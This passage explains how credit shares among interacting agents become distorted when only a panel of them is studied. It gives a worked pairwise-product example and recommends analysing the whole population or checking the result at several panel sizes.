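The investigator cannot always correct the shares afterwards. If the outcome is an average of separate contributions, one scaling factor converts every panel member's share into its share of the whole population's credit. If agents' contributions interact, there may be no such factor. Suppose a group's outcome is the sum, over every pair of agents, of the product of their activity levels, and three agents have levels of 1, 1 and 2. Their shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. If the investigator leaves out one of the less active agents, the other two get 50%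 each, and no single factor converts those equal shares into 30% and 40%.

Users within a panel ranked in nearly the same order as in the full population, even when their shares were badly wrong. An investigator who studied only the four most talkative coding agents might therefore rank them correctly but still greatly exaggerate how much of the norm was due to talkative agents. The researchers recommend analysing the whole population before concluding that one kind of agent drives an outcome, or at least checking that the conclusion holds at several panel sizes.
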